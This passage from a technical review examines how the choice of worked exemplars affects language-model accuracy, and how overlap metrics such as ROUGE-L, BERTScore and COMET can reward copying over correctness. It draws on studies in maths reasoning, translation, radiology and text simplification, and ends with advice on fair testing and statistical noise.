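Better exemplars can also lower accuracy. People wrote many of these solutions for weaker models, but *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, to the problems most similar to each query. All five models tested did worse with exemplars on both AIME 2025, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One exemplar lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one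 exemplar lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8.

Similarity was part of the problem. One query was about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The exemplar used the same digits, but the task was to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into groups that each summed to around 18. The model copied this step, although divisibility by 22 requires something else. BM25 and BERTScore would probably give such an exemplar a high score.

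The paper's remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the exemplar away from the final solution:

1. The model compares the exemplar's question with the query and lists what they have in common and where they differ.
2. It uses this comparison and the exemplar's solution to write down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the query from these notes, without seeing the exemplar's solution.

A longer version also has the model criticise and revise its reasoning. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025. The last two columns show a simpler use of extra compute. The model answers the query 3 or 32 times without exemplars, and the most common answer is taken as final.

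| Model | Zero-shot | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |

The short version beats a vote of 3, which uses the same number of passes over the query. The longer version loses to a vote of 32, though on GPQA it wins with two of the three models. With the remedy, exemplars help modestly instead of hurting, but much of the gain over zero-shot could come from the extra compute. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points.

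Models have been trained heavily on maths, and results in other domains are more mixed. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three random worked exemplars with a plain instruction to reason step by step, using five tasks and three recent models of roughly 8 billion parameters. Exemplars raised the score in seven of the fifteen model-task pairs and lowered it in eight. On the maths task, Gemma 4 gained 10.2 points and Ministral 3 lost 19.4. All three models did worse at following detailed instructions.

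Larger models sometimes gain more from exemplars than smaller ones. In one set of tests by Qiu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.6% zero-shot and at most 85.6% with any of five exemplar prompts. The 70B version rose from 81.8% to as much as 95.8%.

Few tests have used frontier models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would work better. Adding three exemplars had practically no effect, changing its accuracy from 57.65% to 57.89% at low reasoning effort and from 61.10% to 60.41% at high effort. The exemplars covered three levels of difficulty, so this result doesn't show how exemplars similar to the test question would have affected accuracy. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and succeeded in 22.9% of attempts without a demonstration. One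 demonstration didn't improve this rate, perhaps because the model had trouble moving the robot precisely rather than understanding the task.

Exemplars were much more useful when the task was new to the model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a puzzle in which fruit names stand for positions on an unfamiliar graph and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus all improved substantially between 0 and 32 exemplars, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. But the researchers told the models to answer without explanation, and a model that could reason first might have needed fewer exemplars.

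## What evaluation scores show about exemplar choice

A program can check whether a label, a number or a database query is right, and most of the comparisons in the last two sections counted right answers. Translations, summaries and advice have many correct versions, so researchers usually score them by their similarity to a reference answer. Exemplars can raise this score by making answers more correct. They can also raise it just by making the wording, length or format more like the reference, because exemplars and references usually come from the same dataset and often the same writers.

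Suppose the reference answer to the aspirin question is "No, taking aspirin with wine raises the risk of bleeding." Without exemplars, a model answers "It isn't safe, because both can make your stomach bleed." This is correct but shares no words with the reference. Then we add question C to the prompt with its answer, "No, taking aspirin with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding." The model now follows C's wording but gets the facts backwards: "Yes, taking aspirin with wine lowers the risk of bleeding."

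ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Eight of the ten words in the wrong answer match the reference, so that answer scores 0.8, while the correct answer scores 0. BERTScore would give the correct answer some credit, but it might still score the wrong one higher because words like "raises" and "lowers" tend to have similar embeddings.

### Copying from earlier translations

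Professional translators often reuse earlier translations stored in a translation memory. *Retrieving Examples from Memory for Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation* (Bouthors, Crego and Yvon, 2024) compared ways of searching such memories for three kinds of translation system. One was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which received the retrieved translations as exemplars.

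They also measured how much each system copied from its exemplars. Their "copy rate" is the BLEU score between a system's output and the exemplars' translations, so it is high when the output repeats long stretches of them. The table shows BLOOM's results for English-to-French translation with three exemplars, chosen because they needed the fewest word changes to match the query. COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations.

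| Nearest match in the memory | Copy rate | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately close (similarity 0.4 to 0.6) | 51.8 | 47.8 | 35.3 |
| Very close (above 0.6) | 64.7 | 51.5 | 35.1 |

With closer matches, BLOOM copied more and its BLEU rose by 3.7 points, but its COMET didn't rise. We would expect this if the extra copying improved overlap without improving the translations, but it isn't proof, because the two rows cover different sentences, which may differ in difficulty.

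Copying is sometimes sensible, such as when the memory already contains a good translation of a legal phrase. A second system in the study, which edits retrieved translations instead of writing new ones, also copied more when the match was closer. Its BLEU rose from 45.6 to 57.3 and its COMET from 31.3 to 50.7.

Of the three systems, BLOOM had the highest copy rate on the very close matches and the lowest translation scores. Bouthors and colleagues suggest that the model kept too many irrelevant words from the exemplars. However, BLOOM's averages cover seven subject areas and the other systems' cover eleven, so the comparison isn't exact.

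Random exemplars scored about 15 BLEU points below similar ones, a gap that is so large partly because the researchers chose test sentences known to have a close match in the memory. The copy rate doesn't distinguish useful from harmful copying. One could estimate harmful copying by counting the names, numbers and other details that appear in both an answer and an exemplar but not in the query or the reference, since most of those would be errors.

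### Radiology reports

A radiology report ends with an "impression", a short conclusion drawn from the detailed findings. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) had two models write impressions for 599 chest scans ordered to look for blood clots in the lungs. For each scan, they used embeddings to find the 3, 5 or 10 reports with the most similar findings among 11,399 others, and put the findings and impressions from those reports in the prompt.

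| Model | Metric | Zero-shot | Retrieved exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ROUGE-L | 0.256–0.273 | 0.353–0.381 |
| GPT-4o | BERTScore | 0.273–0.300 | 0.351–0.382 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | ROUGE-L | 0.172–0.276 | 0.294–0.425 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | BERTScore | 0.121–0.302 | 0.262–0.435 |

The ranges cover different settings, such as how much randomness the model used. A fixed set of random exemplars also raised the scores, but by less.

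In one case, the radiologist wrote "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" and "No acute findings". With exemplars, GPT-4o wrote the same two lines and got a perfect score. Without them, it wrote five lines, starting with "No evidence of pulmonary embolus" and including several normal results. Both versions reach the same conclusion about clots. The model learned the hospital's usual phrasing and what to leave out from the exemplars.

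That may well be useful, since a busy doctor probably prefers two lines to five, but the metrics can't distinguish it from a more accurate diagnosis. "Positive for acute pulmonary embolism" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 against the radiologist's first line, while GPT-4o's correct zero-shot wording gets 0.2.

Sorin and colleagues say they didn't measure correctness, but a radiologist reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring impressions from each model. Most of GPT-4o's problems (37 of 50) were wrong priorities or unnecessary detail, and most of LLaMA's (34 of 50) were cut-off or malformed text. Five of GPT-4o's impressions and nine of LLaMA's contained invented findings. The review didn't compare the two kinds of prompt, so it can't show whether retrieval made errors rarer. It also left out the high-scoring impressions, where a single wrong word would be easiest to miss.

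The data split may also have favoured retrieval. The 11,998 reports came from 10,681 patients and were split at random by report, so an earlier report on the same patient could serve as an exemplar. In practice, a hospital would often have that earlier report too, but the results may overstate the benefit for new patients.

### Selecting and grading with the same metric

Using one metric for both jobs is circular. If the metric has a bias, for instance towards long sentences, it can select exemplars with that bias, the model can imitate them, and the metric will then reward the result. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this "metric interference". Normally, a metric M grades a model's output h(x) for an input x against a reference r:

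score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output itself depends on the metric, or on a related one, M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

BERTScore can interfere in this way even though it compares inputs when selecting exemplars and outputs when grading answers. If an exemplar's input resembles the query, its output will often resemble the reference answer, and the model may copy from it. BERTScore then grades the answer with the same encoder used to select the exemplar. Sorin and colleagues give a similar warning about their own BERTScore gains, since embeddings had also picked the exemplars. The problem doesn't affect Gupta and colleagues' accuracy results, because a program could check those answers.

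A more direct form of circularity is to select exemplars whose own outputs score well on the evaluation metric. Vadlamannati and Şahin (2023), in *Metric-Based In-context Learning*, did this for text simplification, where the model rewrites a difficult sentence in plainer language. The usual metric, SARI, compares the new sentence with the original and several human-written simplifications, and gives credit for adding, keeping and deleting the right words.

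Their main dataset, ASSET, has ten human simplifications of each sentence. They used SARI to score each simplification against the other nine, then put the highest-scoring pairs in the prompt. Every query gets the same exemplars, so this isn't dynamic selection. They also tried selecting by BERTScore precision, by compression ratio (how much shorter the simplification is than the original), and by the embedding similarity that Liu and colleagues had introduced.

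With the largest GPT-3 model, the best way to select exemplars depended on the evaluation metric. Exemplars chosen by SARI gave the highest SARI scores at every k above 1. Exemplars chosen by BERTScore precision gave the highest BLEU and the lowest SARI at every k. Embedding similarity came second on BLEU but did no better than random choice on SARI.

The exemplars explain much of this. BERTScore precision is highest when a simplification hardly changes the original, and one of the top-ranked exemplars only replaced "developed" with "created". The model learned to change very little, which raises BLEU scores because human simplifications keep many of the original words. BLEU can be badly misleading here. With no exemplars, the smallest model tended to leave sentences almost unchanged. It still scored higher than the largest model on BLEU (69.83 to 60.48), but it scored lower on SARI (26.28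 to 38.49).

The gain from selecting by SARI may still be real. Some of the top SARI exemplars split a long sentence in two, and the model started to do the same. It also replaced a confusing abbreviation, "OEL", with "original English-language". Vadlamannati and Şahin cite earlier research linking sentence splitting to better comprehension. If the gain came only from using the same metric for selection and evaluation, it should appear with every model, but with the two smaller models, selecting by compression ratio generally led to higher SARI scores.

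The gain was small, however. Averaged over all values of k, SARI-selected exemplars scored 46.63 on ASSET, compared with 45.33 for random ones. The best SARI-selected run scored 47.94, and the best random run scored 46.93. Nobody rated the outputs. To check the gain, researchers could show readers pairs of simplifications, one from each kind of prompt at the same k, without identifying which is which. Readers could rate how simple each one is and whether it keeps the meaning, or answer comprehension questions about it.

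### Why a different metric may not be enough

Pombal and colleagues measured interference in two other settings. In the first, they had a model write 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. The table shows the results from English to Chinese, where higher scores are better on every metric.

| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no choice | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
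| By COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| By BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Choosing by COMET or BLEURT raised the score on the metric used and lowered the score on the other, and BLEU fell by 4 to 5 points. In the three other language directions tested, the neural metrics agreed with one another, so choosing by BLEURT and grading by COMET would have shown an improvement. That improvement would not be fully independent evidence, because the two metrics are closely related. Their scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, probably because they have similar training data and designs.

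A comparison with human ratings showed the same kind of distortion, with COMET scores overestimating the quality of translations selected using COMET. Selecting by a metric did improve translations. In earlier studies that Pombal and colleagues cite, people preferred translations selected this way to ordinary output, but scores from the metric used for selection exaggerate the improvement.

In the second setting, a metric selected 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million to train a small model. This is closer to exemplar selection, because the metric scores only the examples, not the model's answers. The distortion was weaker. Most metrics gave higher scores to models trained on selected data than to those trained on random data, but each tended to score the model trained on its own selections higher than the others.

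If exemplar selection behaves the same way, a related metric should be a fair guide to whether selection beats random choice, but a poor guide to which selector is best. CTQScorer's COMET results need particular caution because its network learned from COMET grades.

### How well the graders agree with people

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested evaluation metrics against human checks in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*. Annotators with medical training listed the facts in the computer-written notes and the reference notes, then counted the correct, missing and invented facts.

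For each metric, the researchers computed three correlations with these counts: F for factual accuracy, H for the rate of invented facts and O for the rate of omitted facts. They combined them as

(2F − H − O) / 4

A good metric should have a positive F and a negative H and O, since its score should fall as errors increase. The maximum is 1. The table shows this figure for three datasets, along with the study's overall average, which also includes datasets with a different kind of annotation.

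| Metric | Doctor–patient conversations | Radiology impressions | Long clinical notes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore recall | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| BLEURT | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-1 recall (shared words) | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

BERTScore recall scored highest overall among these five metrics, but counting shared words came within 0.01 of it and did slightly better than BLEURT. Scores often differed more between datasets than between metrics. No metric could be expected to reach 1, because agreement among the annotators averaged only 0.67.

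Recall may look better here than it would with current models. In the conversation dataset, the computer-written notes averaged 15 words and the references 36, so missing facts were a major problem, and recall is good at detecting those. It is bad at detecting invented facts, and its correlation with their rate on that dataset was only 0.02. A modern model that writes long, detailed answers could include everything in the reference, add several false statements and still get a high recall.

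One metric can also show a clear improvement where another shows almost none. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) gave models retrieved medical documents rather than exemplars, but their results raise the same question about scores. On 80 biomedical questions, documents from PubMed raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L from 21.65 to 27.43 but its BERTScore only from 61.72 to 62.88. The researchers conclude that retrieval changed some of the wording but little of the meaning.

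BERTScore usually stays within a narrow range, so a one-point rise may mean more than it seems to. In the radiology study, BERTScore rose nearly as much as ROUGE-L did, but its values there are so low that they are probably rescaled. With a baseline of 0.83, GPT-4o's gain of about 0.08 would have been only 0.014 before rescaling. Comparing gains across metrics therefore requires knowing how much each metric normally varies.

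The same PubMed documents lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 82.8% to 80.9%. In a separate test, increasing the number of solved exemplars from one to three raised its ROUGE-L on open questions from 14.29 to 17.19, but three exemplars reduced multiple-choice accuracy for most of the small models. The two kinds of question came from different datasets, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat a higher ROUGE-L as a sign that the model knows more.

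### Translation into languages with little data

Earlier studies disagreed about whether similar exemplars help translation, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the languages they used. Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, translated from English into French and German, which have plenty of training data, and into Swahili and Wolof, which have much less. They chose exemplars from a pool of 997 professionally translated sentences. The table gives results with ten exemplars on an adapted version of COMET.

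| Model | Language | Random | BM25 | R-BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | French | 86.6 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Mistral 7B | German | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Swahili | 33.8 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Wolof | 36.0 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 46.1 |
| BLOOM 7B | French | 86.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| BLOOM 7B | German | 57.7 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| BLOOM 7B | Swahili | 66.0 | 68.5 | 65.3 | 69.6 |
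| BLOOM 7B | Wolof | 46.4 | 50.4 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

Using similar exemplars barely changed scores in French but changed them by up to 10 points in Swahili and Wolof. BLOOM also gained 3 points in German, which was not officially one of its training languages. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on how well the model already handles the language.

BM25 was second to embeddings in most cases. R-BM25, the re-ranking method that had improved results for Agrawal and colleagues, did worse than plain BM25 and sometimes worse than random choice. Zebaze and colleagues think their pool was too small and uniform to cover every word of a query. In such a pool, a method that looks for query words that the chosen exemplars don't yet cover may have to take sentences that share little else with the query.

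COMET's designers assumed that a translation system would at least write something in the right language. But a language model may produce nothing or reply in the wrong language, and COMET can still give such an output a fairly good score. laCOMET, a version adapted to fix this, gives these outputs 0 and leaves all other scores unchanged.

With this correction, the average score can rise simply because more outputs are in the right language. Suppose every translation into Wolof scores 60 if it is in Wolof and 0 if it isn't. If 60% are in Wolof, the average is 36. If similar exemplars raise the share to 77%, the average rises to about 46, although the translations in Wolof are no better than before. Zebaze and colleagues found that similar exemplars increased the share of outputs in Wolof, and they say that this partly explains the improvement. This benefits readers of Wolof, who can't use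 a translation in another language, but a user whose model already reliably produces Wolof should expect a smaller gain. COMET is also less dependable for Wolof because its encoder doesn't cover the language, although BLEU showed the same overall pattern.

Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*. They translated messages from Belgian reception centres for asylum seekers into 14 languages, choosing exemplars from a pool of only 358 sentences. Similar exemplars consistently beat random ones and zero-shot prompting, with the largest gains for languages with little data, such as Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya. For a Google translation model with 27 billion parameters, five similar exemplars raised the average chrF score, which counts shared sequences of letters, from 55.77 to 61.34. They also reported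 COMET scores, but advise caution with them for the languages with little data.

Messages of this kind share much of their phrasing. For "You have an appointment at the medical unit on 2 October at 10:00", the closest exemplar was about a dental appointment at the same time on the same date. Copying most of its translation would be correct, so a high overlap score is easier to trust here than in open-ended advice. The name of the medical unit would still need checking.

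### A fair test

A comparison of selection metrics is most convincing if it follows a few rules:

1. **Separate the pool from the test set properly.** All reports about one patient, or all remarks from one conversation, should be on the same side of the split. Moerman and colleagues removed exact matches, but near-duplicates like the dental appointment remained. If users will really have such matches available, it is worth reporting results both with and without them.
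2. **Repeat the random baseline.** A single random set may be unusually good or bad. Zebaze and colleagues averaged three, which is a minimum.
3. **Change only the metric.** The number of exemplars, the template and the ordering rule should stay the same, and the total length of the exemplars should be similar. Researchers should choose k on separate data, because the best of twenty settings on the test set will look good partly by luck.
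4. **Score a plain copy.** The nearest exemplar's answer can be graded as if the model had written it, as Liu and colleagues did for factual questions. If this copy already gets most of the score, the metric is mainly measuring the pool.
5. **Grade with something unrelated to the selector.** Exact-match checks are best where they are possible. Otherwise, people who don't know which method produced which answer should judge at least a sample, including high-scoring answers.
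6. **Compare the methods item by item.** Both methods answer the same queries, so the test should use the difference on each one.

When no unrelated grader is available, Pombal and colleagues offer a partial correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict one metric's scores from several others, using models that the first metric did not influence. The prediction then replaces the inflated score. MintAdjust ranked translations more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs they tested, but they have not tried it on exemplar selection.

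Finally, Moerman and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether the differences between systems were significant. This method draws a new test set of the same size from the original sentences, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two systems' scores. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the system with the higher original score does worse. A significant result only means that the difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance. In the radiology study, every gain from retrieval was significant, but it remained unknown whether the impressions were more accurate.

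### How much of a gap is noise

Suppose a method gets 61% of 1,000 test items right. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary between test sets of the same size, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000) = 0.0154

or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that in each direction, so it runs from 58% to 64%. If a second method gets 61.3%, the gap is only a fifth of one standard error.

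A paired test can be more sensitive because it ignores the items that both methods get right or both get wrong. But a gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 items is only three answers. If the second method corrects 103 of the first method's errors and makes 100 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about √203 / 1,000, or 1.4 points. In the most favourable case, the methods disagree on only three items and the second is right on all of them. Even this would not be significant, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 25% of the time.

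If the two methods disagree on 20% of items, a test needs about 85,000 items for a 0.3-point difference to exceed the usual 95% threshold.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with Codex, BERTScore-Recall averaged 61.2% over twelve test splits, and BM25 averaged 60.9%. Averaging over twelve splits makes these figures more precise than a single test's, but if each split had 1,000 items, the standard error of each average would still be about 0.45 points, larger than the 0.3-point gap. Set-BSR led BERTScore-Recall by 9.1 points, about twenty times that standard error, so chance in the choice of test items can't explain its lead.
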